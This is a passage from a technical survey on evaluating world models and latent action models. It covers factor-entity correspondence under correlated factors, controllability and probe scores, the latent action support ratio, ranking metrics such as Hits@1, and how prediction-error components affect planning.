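Brady and colleagues allow objects to depend on one another, as cups and tables do, but require every combination of their properties to be possible. A driver who never leaves the car breaks that condition. If the training video never shows the driver apart from the car, a model does not need to store them separately to predict it well. The same applies to a gripper and a cup it never releases.

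Partial dependence can favour mixed factors even when the entities sometimes move separately. Suppose a green agent follows a red one, and their positions have a correlation of 0.9. If the positions are jointly normal with equal variance, their sum and difference are independent. A model that assumes independent factors therefore fits the data better by storing the sum and difference, which give the pair's location and separation, than by storing each agent's position. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) proves more generally that when the true factors are correlated, a model that assumes independent factors cannot reach the best possible fit with a disentangled code.

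*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that correlated properties cannot be encoded in independent parts of a code, even with full supervision. It instead proposes requiring the parts to be independent only among examples that share the same value of a property.

The true factors of a flock are not obvious. Wang and colleagues expect FLAM to put birds that fly together in one factor if it has few factors and to separate them if it has more. It similarly merged two grid agents that always acted alike. One factor for the flock may be enough to predict its path, but a tester who wants to count the birds or follow an injured one needs a factor for each bird.

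A correspondence score depends on that choice. Take a scene with three birds and a dog. Assume that each bird matters equally and that the tester uses the importance-based formulas for disentanglement (D) and completeness (C):

| Model | Tester lists the flock and the dog | Tester lists each bird and the dog |
|---|---|---|
| One factor for the flock, one for the dog | D = 1, C = 1 | D = 0.41, C = 1 |
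| One factor per bird, one for the dog | D = 1, C = 0.60 | D = 1, C = 1 |

Each model scores perfectly against one list of factors and poorly against the other. Dang-Nhu quotes Kim and Mnih, who developed the FactorVAE score, as admitting that their definition of disentanglement does not allow for correlated factors or hierarchies of factors. Dang-Nhu scores each level of a hierarchy separately, so a tester could report one score for flocks and another for birds. To test whether a model separates the driver from the car, the tester also needs footage in which the driver gets out.

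## Testing whether latent actions describe what entities do

A factor can match the red agent perfectly while its latent action describes something other than red's move, such as red's position or a flicker in the floor. Checking this requires recorded actions.

### What it means to capture an action

Suppose red's latent action stores the direction red faces after its move. If that direction is north, red may have turned left from east, turned right from west, or already been facing north. When all starting directions and all four actions are equally likely, the latent action alone gives no information about what red did. Combined with the current frame, it identifies every turn.

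Schmidt and Jiang anticipated that one latent action can stand for different true actions in different states, because their inverse and forward models both receive the earlier frames. They don't regard this as necessarily a problem, but they discourage it by limiting the model to a set of discrete codes, which it has to reuse across states. Consistent meaning matters most to someone playing inside the model, who needs each button to do the same thing in every scene.

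Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Gain*, use a looser definition. A latent action functions as an action to the extent that it adds information about the action or its effect beyond what the current state and plausible non-action cues provide. Under this definition, a latent action may mean different things in different states, and it may also describe the background.

Latent actions can encode background content, as the robot-video experiment by Lee and colleagues showed. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) connects the training of a linear latent action model to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most, whether the agent or the background causes the variation.

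### Replacing inferred actions with random ones

Bruce and colleagues devised a controllability score for Genie that needs no action labels. The tester generates the same clip twice from the same starting frame, once with the latent actions that the inverse model inferred from the real clip and once with latent actions drawn at random. If x is the real frame at step t, x̂ the frame from inferred actions and x̂′ the frame from random ones, the score is

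$$\Delta_t\text{PSNR}=\text{PSNR}(x_t,\hat x_t)-\text{PSNR}(x_t,\hat x'_t)$$

Bruce and colleagues report this score at t = 4. A score of zero means that the choice of latent action makes no difference to how well the generated frame matches the real one. A high score means that the choice matters, but not that the latent action describes an action. A model whose latent actions carried a compressed copy of the next frame would score higher than one whose latent actions held only the agents' moves, because inferred latent actions would give it an almost perfect picture and random ones a wrong picture.

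The score also depends on picture quality. Suppose inferred codes always put the red agent in the right cell, while random codes put it in the wrong one, which adds a squared error of 0.0078 on the 8 by 8 grid. A model whose decoder adds an error of 0.0001 to every frame then scores 19.0 dB, and one whose decoder adds 0.001 scores 9.5 dB, although both respond to actions equally well.

Controllability and prediction can rank models differently. In *Inter-environmental world modeling for continuous and compositional dynamics* (2025), Genie had a higher PSNR than the proposed model (21.16 against 20.82 dB) but a lower controllability score (0.78 against 1.13 dB). Both gaps are small, and a score of 0.78 dB means that inferred actions lowered the squared error by only about 16% compared with random ones. Controllability scores also depend on the number of steps t, so scores for different values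 of t are not comparable. *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024), which describes a reimplementation of Genie, reports a score of only 0.4 dB at the first step and attributes it to the lack of motion information at the start.

### Decoding the recorded action

When the true actions are labelled, the usual test is to train a linear probe to predict them from the latent actions. Lee and colleagues, like many others, report the probe's *normalised mean squared error*, which is its mean squared error divided by the variance of the true actions. A score of 0 means perfect prediction, and always predicting the average action gives a score of 1.

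Probe results depend on which version of the latent action the probe receives. UniVLA, a robot-control model, infers a continuous latent action and then rounds it to discrete codes. *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (Xie, Feng et al., 2026) reports a probe error of 0.59 for the continuous version of a fine-tuned UniVLA and 0.75 for the codes on Bridge, a collection of real robot videos. Because UniVLA's policy uses the codes, the lower error overstates the information available to it.

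A probe trained and tested on similar scenes can also fail to reveal that a latent action's meaning changes between scenes. In *Olaf-World*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to classify latent actions inferred from game video as one of eight actions. For AdaWorld, the average F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.60 when the probe was trained and tested on first-person video, but 0.48 when the same probe was tested on third-person video. The score for their own model, which was trained to give similar motions similar latent actions across clips, fell from 0.81 to 0.63. They explain that ordinary training never compares latent actions from different clips, so "move forward" can point in different directions of the latent space in different scenes.

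A good probe score does not rule out unrelated content in the latent action either. Xie and colleagues tested this on simulated walking and hopping bodies in front of moving natural video. A linear probe on the latent action of LAPO, Schmidt and Jiang's model, recovered up to 79% of the variance in the pattern of background change. Xie and colleagues also edited pairs of frames so that either the background or the body stood still, and measured how much each edit changed the latent action. The background accounted for 76% of the combined change for LAPO and 9% for their own model. This second test needs masks of the body but no action labels.

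A more basic problem is that the recorded action may be predictable without any latent action. In one robot recording that Zhou and colleagues show, the grippers are already touching the material they handle, so a single frame largely reveals the next movement. A probe could therefore predict the action well from a latent action that only copied the current state or encoded how much of the task was finished. A probe that receives both the state and the latent action also has more inputs than a probe on the state alone, so it may do better even if the latent action adds no information. For example, a latent action that contained only the squares of the joint angles could help a linear probe.

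### Training a policy on latent actions

In the FLAM study's policy test, a decoder turned latent actions into real ones before policy training. Schmidt and Jiang instead train the policy to predict latent actions from the current frame, then use a small decoder to translate its output into real actions. With about 200 labelled transitions for the decoder, this policy outperformed one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning for 4 million steps.

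This test is the closest to practical use, but its result depends on the policy and the decoder as well as the latent actions. A latent action that is the same for every transition is easy for a policy to predict but useless for control. Many decoders also receive the current frame, so they can predict the action partly from the scene. A comparison policy trained only on the labelled transitions, such as the one in the FLAM study, shows how much of the success comes from the labels.

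### The latent action support ratio

Zhou and colleagues designed the *latent action support ratio* (LASR) to separate information in the latent action from what the state and other cues already reveal. The tester needs recordings that include the robot's state, its action and the next state. There are two quantities to predict, the recorded action and the change in the state over one step. For each, the tester trains three predictors of the same type, with the same loss and the same training episodes:

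1. The first receives only the current state.
2. The second receives the state and the latent action.
3. The third receives the state and a non-action cue, either the fraction of the episode completed or the identity of the episode. The tester picks whichever cue works better on a separate set of validation episodes.

All three then make predictions on episodes that played no part in training or in choosing the cue. If their errors are E_state, E_Z and E_control, the score is

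$$\rho=\frac{E_Z}{\min(E_{\text{state}},\,E_{\text{control}})}$$

A score below 1 means that the latent action helped more than both alternatives. Suppose the error in predicting red's action is 0.040 from the state alone, 0.036 from the state and the latent action, and 0.032 from the state and the time elapsed. The ratio is 0.036/0.032, or about 1.13, so knowing the time helped more than the latent action did, even though the latent action reduced the error by 10%, which many papers would report as a success.

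Repeating the test on five different splits of the episodes gives ten ratios, five for each of the two quantities. GeoLASR is their geometric mean, and WorstLASR is the largest. Two hypothetical ratios of 0.75 and 1.13 would have a geometric mean of 0.92 and a worst case of 1.13, so the average can look good even when one ratio shows a failure.

Before scoring any model, the tester replaces the latent action with the recorded action and checks that the worst ratio is below 1. If it isn't, even the true action adds nothing beyond the other cues, so the tester can't use the recording to tell good latent actions from bad ones. Data from grid agents that always walk forward until something blocks them would fail this check.

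### What LASR found on robot data

Zhou and colleagues scored five released models on two datasets. The first contains 2,048 transitions from 49 recordings of a robot handling a battery. They chose half of these transitions because their states were similar to those of other transitions with different actions. The second comes from five simulated tasks in which the robot took four different actions from each of 515 starting states, so a model could not infer the action from the state alone.

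For the simulated tasks, they also used a probe to turn each latent action into a robot command, ran the command from the saved starting state, and checked which of the four actions its effect matched. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Latent action from | Battery task, average | Battery task, worst | Simulated tasks, average | Simulated tasks, worst | Correct action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
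| DiLA | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.688 | 0.719 | 65.6 |
| LaWAM | 0.891 | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.870 | 48.6 |
| LAPA | 0.922 | 0.966 | 0.831 | 0.849 | 50.4 |
| UniVLA | 1.009 | 1.077 | 1.010 | 1.049 | 25.4 |
| MVP-LAM | 1.095 | 1.157 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 26.8 |
| Recorded action | 0 | 0.174 | about 0 | 0.002 | – |

*DiLA*, a model that sends spatial layout and visual detail through separate pathways, scores best, but its score is still far from that of the recorded action. The recorded action's worst ratio on the battery task, 0.174, must come from predicting the change in state, since predicting the action from itself is trivial. DiLA's worst ratio for predicting the change in state was 0.796. In the worst case, the recorded action therefore removed about 83% of the remaining error, while DiLA's latent action removed about 20%.

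In one check, 20 of 50 ratios would have passed with the state as the only reference, but 8 of these failed once the non-action cue was included as a third predictor. In one case for LAPA, the errors (in units of 0.0001) were 2.3113 from the state, 2.3075 with the latent action and 2.2926 with the non-action cue, so the ratio of the latent action's error to the cue's was 1.007. On the battery task, however, episode progress was the better cue in all ten comparisons, because the predictor could not learn anything about the identity of an episode it had never encountered.

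Ranking the models by average LASR on the simulated tasks gives the same order as ranking them by correct actions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the commands came from a probe similar to the predictors used to compute LASR. If the probe predicts the action badly, both scores get worse.

WorstLASR can also hide the worst failures, because each of its ten ratios pools all five simulated tasks. On the peg-insertion task, DiLA scored 1.015, LAPA 1.214 and LaWAM 1.312, although their worst-case scores in the table are all well below 1. A tester should therefore compute the ratio for each task separately.

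### When LASR misleads

A low ratio does not prove that the latent action represents an action. Zhou and colleagues point out that a latent action would score zero if it copied the future quantity. They demonstrated a milder version of this problem by replacing the latent action with visual features of the next frame. The average score was 0.985, and all ten ratios were below 1, so the features would have passed the test.

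They then tested DiLA for this problem. In the simulator, they kept the starting state, the action and the robot's resulting movement the same, but shifted an object before drawing the next frame. DiLA's average score rose from 0.744 to 0.989, so almost all of its advantage disappeared. Its latent action evidently responds to other changes in the scene as well as to what the robot did. Changing the camera angle had little effect, raising the average from 0.744 to 0.763.

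Zhou and colleagues also warn that a latent action with a ratio of 1 or more may still contain action information, because the result depends on the type of predictor, the quantities it predicts, the cues and the data. When they replaced the linear predictors with small neural networks, LAPA's average on the simulated tasks improved from 0.831 to 0.763, so part of its information was not in linear form. The size of the latent action also affects the ratio. On the battery task, UniVLA and MVP-LAM supplied 512 numbers for each transition, but the predictors had only about 1,200 training examples. The two models may have scored above 1 partly because the predictors fitted noise. With every latent action reduced to eight numbers, MVP-LAM's average on the simulated tasks was just below 1.

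LASR did not predict which policies succeed. Zhou and colleagues ran UniVLA's official policy on ten simulated tasks, and it succeeded in 477 of 500 attempts. The latent action codes from these runs scored 1.04, while activations inside the policy network scored 0.77. A policy can therefore succeed even when its codes fail the test. Across 50 combinations of task and random seed, the correlation between LASR and success was −0.16 (95% interval −0.60 to 0.39). This result is inconclusive, partly because the policy nearly always succeeded, which left little variation to explain.

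### Who acted

All these scores depend on the tester knowing whose action to look for. Nam and colleagues argue that video alone can't settle this. An action and other influences, such as a moving camera or another agent, together produce a physical change, which the camera turns into a visual change. Information can be lost at both steps, because different combinations of action and outside influence can cause the same physical change, and different physical changes can look the same on screen. They compare this to squaring a number, where a result of 1 could come from either 1 or −1.

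A person could control the red agent with a joystick while a program controls the other three grid agents. The same video could be produced if the person controlled blue and the program controlled red. A model might describe all four moves perfectly, but the tester could not tell from any score computed from the video alone which move was the player's. The tester needs at least a few action labels, or a definition that treats every agent as an actor.

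On the grid, the recorded actions of all four agents would allow the second option. A tester could compute LASR for every pairing of a latent action with an agent. If the agents act independently and each latent action describes one agent, four of the 16 ratios should be low and the other 12 close to 1. A latent action that described both red and green would have two low ratios.

Nam and colleagues propose to learn a vocabulary of small local movements first and then combine them into one latent action, using a few labelled recordings to connect it to real actions. They tested two versions, OTF-LAM-Pixel, which predicts pixels, and OTF-LAM-DINO, which predicts image features, on two simulated running bodies with distracting backgrounds. Every method used 32 labelled recordings. The table shows average returns, with standard deviations in brackets:

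| Model | Cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| LAPO, 128 numbers | 11.5 (7.2) | 28.7 (7.6) |
| LAPO, 256 numbers | 13.6 (5.4) | 23.9 (2.8) |
| FLAM, 4 factors | 40.5 (27.8) | 28.4 (6.3) |
| FLAM, 8 factors | 26.3 (16.9) | 29.7 (7.3) |
| OTF-LAM-Pixel | 20.5 (19.7) | 27.5 (7.5) |
| OTF-LAM-DINO | 43.8 (27.0) | 28.9 (8.2) |

On the cheetah, FLAM with four factors and OTF-LAM-DINO both scored about three times as high as LAPO. The difference between FLAM and OTF-LAM-DINO is well within the noise, and Nam and colleagues report OTF-LAM-DINO at the best of four vocabulary sizes. At another size, it scored 33.1, below FLAM. On the walker, the models show no clear difference. The cheetah is the only acting body in its scene, so FLAM's result there can't show that it assigns actions to the right agents.

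The same experiments separately measured how accurately policies predict latent actions and how accurately a decoder recovers the true actions from them, both of which affect a policy's return. Policies learned to predict LAPO's latent actions slightly more accurately than OTF-LAM-DINO's, but a decoder recovered the true actions much more accurately from OTF-LAM-DINO's.

Increasing the number of labelled recordings from 16 to 128 also helped the two models by different amounts. On the cheetah, the return of OTF-LAM-DINO with a vocabulary of 16 movements rose from 34.1 to 60.7, while LAPO's rose from 4.8 to 14.7. On the walker, LAPO did not improve. Nam and colleagues' decoder also receives the current frame, and they include no policy trained on the labels alone, so the results don't show how much of each return comes from the latent actions.

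### Driving a video generator with decoded commands

Xie and colleagues tested whether latent actions could move a robot in generated video. They inferred latent actions from a real clip and translated them into robot commands with a linear decoder fitted on other clips. They then fed the commands to a version of the Cosmos video generator that accepts them, which generated video from the clip's first frame. The generator was frozen, so every model's commands ran through the same simulator.

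This arrangement prevents one kind of leak, in which the latent action passes the next frame's background to the generator, because a command has only seven or ten numbers, for the arm's movement, rotation and gripper. The test therefore measures what the decoder can extract, with errors weighted by their effect on the video.

They compared each generated video with the real one using PSNR and an accuracy score for the arm's path. As references, they also ran the generator on the true commands and on another clip's commands. IRASim is another set of robot videos.

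| Source of the commands | PSNR, IRASim (dB) | Arm path, IRASim | Arm path, Bridge | Arm path, RT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True actions | 26.05 | 97.1 | 65.6 | 86.9 |
| Another clip's actions | 21.46 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 21.6 |
| UniVLA, as released | 21.96 | 41.9 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| UniVLA, fine-tuned | 22.38 | 51.1 | 41.6 | 48.2 |
| UniVLA, fine-tuned with optical flow | 21.89 | 39.5 | 42.6 | 56.4 |
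| Agent-State LAM | 23.35 | 67.5 | 45.8 | 53.3 |

Xie and colleagues' own model, Agent-State LAM, compresses each frame into a short code trained to distinguish the frame from its neighbours. This training favours the robot's changing pose over the background that the frames share. On the arm's path, Agent-State LAM covers 49% to 55% of the distance between the two references, compared with 30% to 45% for the fine-tuned UniVLA. Even with the true commands, the path score on Bridge is only 65.6, so the generator limits what any latent action can achieve there.

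The lower reference, which runs the generator on another clip's commands, is too easy to beat. On IRASim, commands decoded from the released UniVLA explained only 5% of the variance in the arm's true movement, yet they got a path score of 41.9, compared with 31.0 for another clip's commands. Another clip's commands push the arm in the wrong direction, while a decoder that has learned almost nothing outputs roughly the average command. Running the generator on that average command would give a stricter lower reference.

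A model can also score well on the path while missing other parts of the action. Agent-State LAM's commands explained 34% to 48% of the variance in the arm's movement through space, but only 1% to 14% of the variance in its wrist rotation. Xie and colleagues suggest that these rotations may cause changes too subtle or ambiguous to recover from video.

They also applied commands decoded from one clip to the first frame of another, to test whether an inferred movement carries over to a different scene. No real footage shows the correct result, so they compared the output with what the generator produced from the true commands. On IRASim, Agent-State LAM had a path score of 66.8, and the next best model scored 54.3. On RT-1, the version of UniVLA trained with optical flow was again slightly ahead, at 46.8 against 45.4.

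## Whether predictions respond correctly to a changed action, and whether planning benefits

A planner compares the outcomes a world model predicts for different actions from the same starting state. The predictions can all be inaccurate, as long as the planner still ranks the better action higher. Many world models used for planning, including LeWM, have no decoder, so testers usually measure their errors in the latent state.

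### Errors measured in the latent state

To measure latent-state error, the tester encodes the true future frame and takes the mean squared difference between that code and the predicted one. Unlike pixel values, which have a fixed range, codes can have any scale. If an encoder's outputs shrink to a tenth of their size and the dynamics network shrinks its predictions to match, the error falls by a factor of 100 even though the model is no better. Latent errors from two different encoders are therefore not comparable.

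If the encoder gives every frame the same code, the dynamics network can predict that code perfectly and the error is zero. Researchers call this *collapse*. LeWM's training guards against it with a regulariser, an extra term that pushes the codes towards a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, compared ordinary LeWM models with versions trained without this term. The error of predictions five steps ahead fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about 0.000002, while the planner's success rate fell on all four simulated tasks:

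| Task | What the planner must do | Success with the regulariser (%) | Success without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | Push a block to a goal pose | 92 | 2 |
| TwoRoom | Move an agent to a goal position | 88 | 40 |
| Reacher | Bring a jointed arm to a goal pose | 55.6 | 18 |
| Cube | Move a block to a goal position | 74 | 48 |

Most of these rates come from only 50 attempts, so they are rough, but chance cannot explain a drop from 92% to 2%.

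Dividing the error by the variance of the codes removes the effect of scale but doesn't detect partial collapse. In a game with many levels, an encoder could store each level's layout and ignore the players. Its codes would vary between levels but still be trivial to predict.

Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between codes instead of the distance, has a similar weakness. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* reports a test that hid large parts of each clip from VideoPrism, a network trained partly to match videos with text. The cosine similarity between its codes for the partly hidden and complete clips stayed above 0.98, but a probe's accuracy at naming the action fell to 2.7%. With V-JEPA 2.1, probe accuracy on the same clips was still 46.1%.

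### Ranking the true outcome among others

Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019), in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, proposed a score that depends on the order of distances instead of their size. They used it to evaluate C-SWM, a world model with slots and no decoder. The model predicts the code that should follow a sequence of actions. The tester then encodes the true outcome and a set of reference states from other episodes, and sorts them all by their distance from the prediction. *Hits@1* is the share of predictions for which the true outcome is the nearest. *Mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the true outcome's place in the list:

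$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_n}$$

If the true outcome ranks first in two tests, second in a third and fourth in a fourth, Hits@1 is 50% and MRR is 0.69. Multiplying every code by the same number doesn't change the ranking, so these metrics can compare models whose codes have different scales.

On a 5 by 5 grid with five movable objects, C-SWM scored 99.9% on Hits@1 ten steps ahead, compared with 6.5% for a model trained to reconstruct images. On the Atari game Pong, the best version of C-SWM had a single slot and scored 11.5%, while the version with five slots scored 5.3%.

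These percentages depend heavily on the reference states. *The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models* (Biza, van der Pol and Kipf, 2021) fixed two of the five grid objects in place throughout each episode. C-SWM's score ten steps ahead dropped from 100% to 12%, because its learned representation now stored little except the positions of the two fixed objects. C-SWM learns by telling true next states from random ones, and the two objects have 25 × 24 = 600 possible placements, usually enough to tell episodes apart.

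A code like that can still score high if the reference set is small. With 100 test episodes, there is about an 85% chance that none of the other 99 has the same placement, so a code that stored nothing about the moving objects would score at least that much. With the 10,000 episodes that Kipf and colleagues used for their grid, about 17 others would share the placement, and the same code would score about 6%.

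Biza and colleagues also collected Atari data that started from many different points in a game. C-SWM's ten-step score rose from 9% to 42% on Pong and from 17% to 97% on Space Invaders, although they had expected this data to be harder. The scores probably rose because more varied reference states are easier to rule out. They therefore proposed a local version of Hits@1, in which the reference states come from the same episode. On Space Invaders, some training changes lowered the usual score but raised the local one.

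*Binding Actions to Objects in World Models* (Biza, Platt and colleagues, 2022) used 1,000 reference states instead of 100 on the same games, and the ten-step scores were 75% on Space Invaders and 11% on Pong. It also reports a correlation of 0.82 between C-SWM's slots on Space Invaders (1 means that all the slots carry the same information), although the model ranked the true outcome first 97% of the time one step ahead. A high ranking score is therefore poor evidence of factor-entity correspondence.

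A nearly collapsed code can even get a perfect score. *Slot Structured World Models* (Collu, Majellaro et al., 2024) tested two versions of C-SWM in a simulated world where an agent pushes coloured shapes. One scored between 19% and 24% ten steps ahead. The other, which had fewer feature maps per object, scored 100% at every horizon on every test set. But its encoder had failed to give each object its own slot, and the codes of successive states were only about 0.00001 apart. According to the paper, an error too small to affect the ranking in such a compact space can correspond to a very different picture. Ties are another possible cause of perfect scores. If the program lists the true outcome first among exactly equal codes, a fully collapsed model scores 100%.

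For planning, drawing the reference states from other episodes is a problem. On the four-agent grid, a model that always predicts no change is wrong by at most one cell or one quarter-turn per agent. In a state from another episode, all four agents are usually somewhere else. The no-change model would therefore rank the true outcome first in most one-step tests without using any action. If the reference states were instead the outcomes of other actions from the same start, the model could not tell which outcome was the true one.

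### Splitting the error into two parts

Min and colleagues build their test on such same-start comparisons. They restore the simulator to exactly the same state K times and run a different action sequence each time. For sequence j, let z_j be the code of the true outcome, p_j the model's prediction and e_j = p_j − z_j the error. Writing each error as the average error ē plus a remainder gives

$$\frac1K\sum_j\lVert e_j\rVert^2=\lVert\bar e\rVert^2+\frac1K\sum_j\lVert e_j-\bar e\rVert^2+\frac2K\Big\langle\bar e,\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)\Big\rangle$$

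The remainders add up to zero, so the last term is zero. This leaves a *common* part, which is the same for every action, and a *response* part, which measures how badly the model predicts the differences between actions.

Suppose the state is a single number and two actions lead to 10 and 12. Model A predicts 12 and 14, both 2 too high, so its mean squared error is 4, all of it common. Model B predicts 11 for both actions. Its mean squared error is only 1, all of it in the response, but its predictions don't distinguish the two actions.

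If the goal is 20, the second action is better, and planning with model A selects it because the predicted 14 is closer to 20 than the predicted 12. Planning with model B picks an action at random. If the goal is 12, the second action reaches it exactly, but model A predicts that the first action will, so planning with model A always selects the wrong action, while the random choice with model B is right half the time. The second action is better for any goal above 11, but planning with model A selects it only for goals above 13, so it errs only for goals between 11 and 13.

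With longer codes, the common error changes the difference in cost between actions i and j by

$$2\,\langle\bar p-\bar z,\;p_i-p_j\rangle$$

if the planner measures cost as squared distance to the goal. Only the component of the common error that lies along the predicted difference between the actions can affect the choice. A huge common error at right angles to that difference has no effect.

Factor-entity correspondence may therefore matter for planning. Suppose a planner wants red in column 4 and blue in column 6, where blue already is. Red can end up in column 3 or 4, and the model wrongly puts blue in column 7 in both cases. If the code stores the two columns separately, the squared distances to the goal are 2 for column 3 and 1 for column 4, so the planner correctly chooses column 4. If the code instead stores red + blue and red + 2 × blue, the squared distances are 1 and 5, and the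 planner chooses column 3 because the error in blue's position affects the comparison between red's positions. A code that only rotates the two columns would preserve the distances and therefore the correct choice, as the result of Klindt and colleagues implies.

The response part has its own structure. Let g be the size of the predicted responses relative to the true ones, and c the cosine of the angle between them. The response error, as a fraction of the true responses' squared size, is

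$$Q=1+g^2-2gc=(1-c^2)+(g-c)^2$$

A model that ignores its action input has g = 0 and Q = 1. If a model's responses are the right size (g = 1) but their direction is poor (c = 0.3), Q is 1.4. Shrinking them to g = 0.3 lowers Q to 0.91 without improving their direction. Squared error therefore favors responses that are too small, just as it favors blurred images.

Min and colleagues found both problems in trained models. On TwoRoom, DINO-WM's responses were about the right size (g = 1.05) but poorly aligned with the correct direction (c = 0.29), giving a Q of 1.5, which is worse than ignoring the action. On PushT, training LeWM further with squared error reduced g from 0.71 to 0.25 for predictions 20 steps ahead, with no clear change in the direction of its responses.

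Simpler tests, such as shuffling or blanking out the actions, can show that a model uses its action input but not that it uses it correctly. When the researchers ran these tests, one-step error rose in all 20 combinations of model and task, so every model was using the input.

### Which part matters for choosing an action

The planner in these experiments uses the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), which draws many random action sequences, keeps those whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal, draws new sequences similar to the ones it kept, and repeats. For each of 256 starting states per task, Min and colleagues took the 300 sequences from the final round of LeWM's planner. They ran every sequence in the simulator and had four other models (PLDM, PreJEPA, DINO-WM and DreamerV3) predict the outcomes.

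They then used the true outcomes to repair the predictions in two ways. One repair replaced the average prediction with the average true outcome and kept the predicted differences between sequences. The other kept the average prediction and replaced those differences with the true ones. After each repair, they computed the rank correlation between the model's cost and the true physical distance to the goal, and the average physical error of the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.

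The common part was the larger one in 14 of the 16 pairs of model and task. In six of these 14, repairing only the response improved both measures more than repairing only the common part, even though it left more latent error. Repairing the common part was not reliably better on either measure in any pair, and most of the remaining comparisons were inconclusive. An earlier sample of 64 starts per task gives an idea of the sizes involved:

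| Model and task | Common part's share of the error (%) | Rank correlation, no repair | Common part repaired | Response repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Reacher | 92 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| PreJEPA, Reacher | 90 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| PreJEPA, TwoRoom | 76 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| DreamerV3, PushT | 69 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| PLDM, PushT | 58 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| DreamerV3, Reacher | 37 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

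For DINO-WM on Reacher, removing 92% of the latent error left the ranking almost unchanged, and removing the other 8% improved it greatly.

The response repair has an advantage in this comparison, since it supplies 300 true vectors for each start and the other repair supplies one average. The experiment therefore shows which errors hurt the choice but not which are easier to fix. A further test suggests that the pattern of the responses matters more than their overall size. Combining the true pattern with the predicted overall size beat combining the predicted pattern with the true overall size, on both measures, in all 12 pairs that don't involve Cube.

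Whether the common part dominates also depends on which action sequences are compared. The sequences in a planner's final round resemble one another, so their true outcomes differ little. With four different action sequences from each start, the response part was between 49% and 76% of the error and was the larger part in 15 of 16 pairs.

A separate experiment with LeWM gave the opposite result. The researchers averaged the 30 best action sequences, as the planner does, and executed the average. On PushT and Reacher, repairing the common part brought the result closer to the goal than repairing the response did. The same pattern already appeared in the 30 individual sequences, so averaging did not cause it. The two experiments used different models and starting states, and nobody has isolated which difference matters.

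### Where the right order gets lost

Even a perfect prediction won't help if distance in the latent state is a poor measure of distance to the goal. To separate the two problems, Min and colleagues scored the same 300 sequences twice at each of 64 starts, once from LeWM's predicted outcomes and once from the encoded true outcomes. The table gives the rank correlation of each cost with the true physical error:

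| Task | Cost from predicted outcomes | Cost from true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.464 | 0.975 |
| PushT | 0.193 | 0.631 |
| TwoRoom | 0.060 | 0.300 |
| Cube | 0.020 | 0.033 |

On Reacher, LeWM's encoder orders the outcomes almost perfectly, but the dynamics network loses much of that order. On Cube, this distance gives a useless ranking even for the true outcomes, so better predictions wouldn't help a planner that relies on it. The other four models did no better on Cube.

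The 30 best sequences by predicted outcome and the 30 best by true outcome shared an average of 2.6 to 4.1 sequences, depending on the task, while two random choices of 30 from 300 would share three. The model therefore contributes little to the final choice among similar plans. The planner may still do better than chance overall, because the sequences had already survived several rounds of its selection.

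Lower prediction error during training did not reliably improve the ranking. Over ten epochs of LeWM's training, the error relative to the size of the true responses fell by 82% on PushT and 68% on TwoRoom. The correlation between predicted cost and physical error rose from 0.06 to 0.19 on PushT and did not clearly change on TwoRoom.

### From better responses to better planning

The repairs use true outcomes, which a working planner doesn't have, so Min and colleagues tried to train LeWM to respond better to changed actions. They kept the encoder frozen and retrained the dynamics network three times with each of six objectives on each of four tasks. They then tested three of the objectives on 256 episodes per task in *closed-loop planning*, where the planner acts, observes the result and plans again.

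The objective that added a target for the change at each step lowered the response error on Reacher by 8.4% compared with ordinary retraining. Planning success there changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −8.1 to +3.5. On the other tasks, its effect on success ranged from −0.7 to +1.2 points, and every interval included zero. The experiment can't rule out a gain of about three points on most tasks, so better responses could still help planning. But an 8% improvement in the response score was too small, or too loosely connected to success, to produce a visible gain in 256 episodes. Ordinary retraining clearly lowered success on PushT, from 89.1% to 82.4%.

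### Reading the effect of an action from the latent state

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, approaches the same question with probes. The test has three stages, and the tester goes on only if the model passes the stage before:

1. A linear probe must be able to read the quantity of interest, such as a running robot's speed, from the codes of real frames.
2. The same probe, applied to the codes of true outcomes, must detect how much a change of action altered that quantity.
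3. The model predicts the outcomes itself, and the tester checks whether the probe finds the same effects in the predicted codes.

Without the first two stages, a failure at the third could mean that the code never contained the speed or that the probe was too crude to detect the effect.

Vakalis ran the test on two simulated bodies: Cheetah, which runs, and Finger, which spins a hinged object. The simulator applied different motor pulses from the same starting state, and the probe measured the effect five steps later. The table gives R² values. A model that predicts no effect from any pulse would score about 0 in the last column.

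| Body and model | Current state | Effects in true outcomes | Effects in predicted outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWM (3 runs) | 0.579 to 0.609 | 0.127 to 0.198 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 runs) | Passed | About 0.390 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger, LeWM (3 runs) | 0.539 to 0.555 | 0.733 to 0.789 | −0.869, 0.287, 0.367 |

On Cheetah, LeWM's predicted effects were far worse than predicting no effect. Its predicted change in the whole code had a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89 with the true change, but the component that the probe decodes as speed was nearly at right angles to the true effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Measuring error over the whole code would have missed this problem. PreJEPA instead predicted almost no effect on speed.

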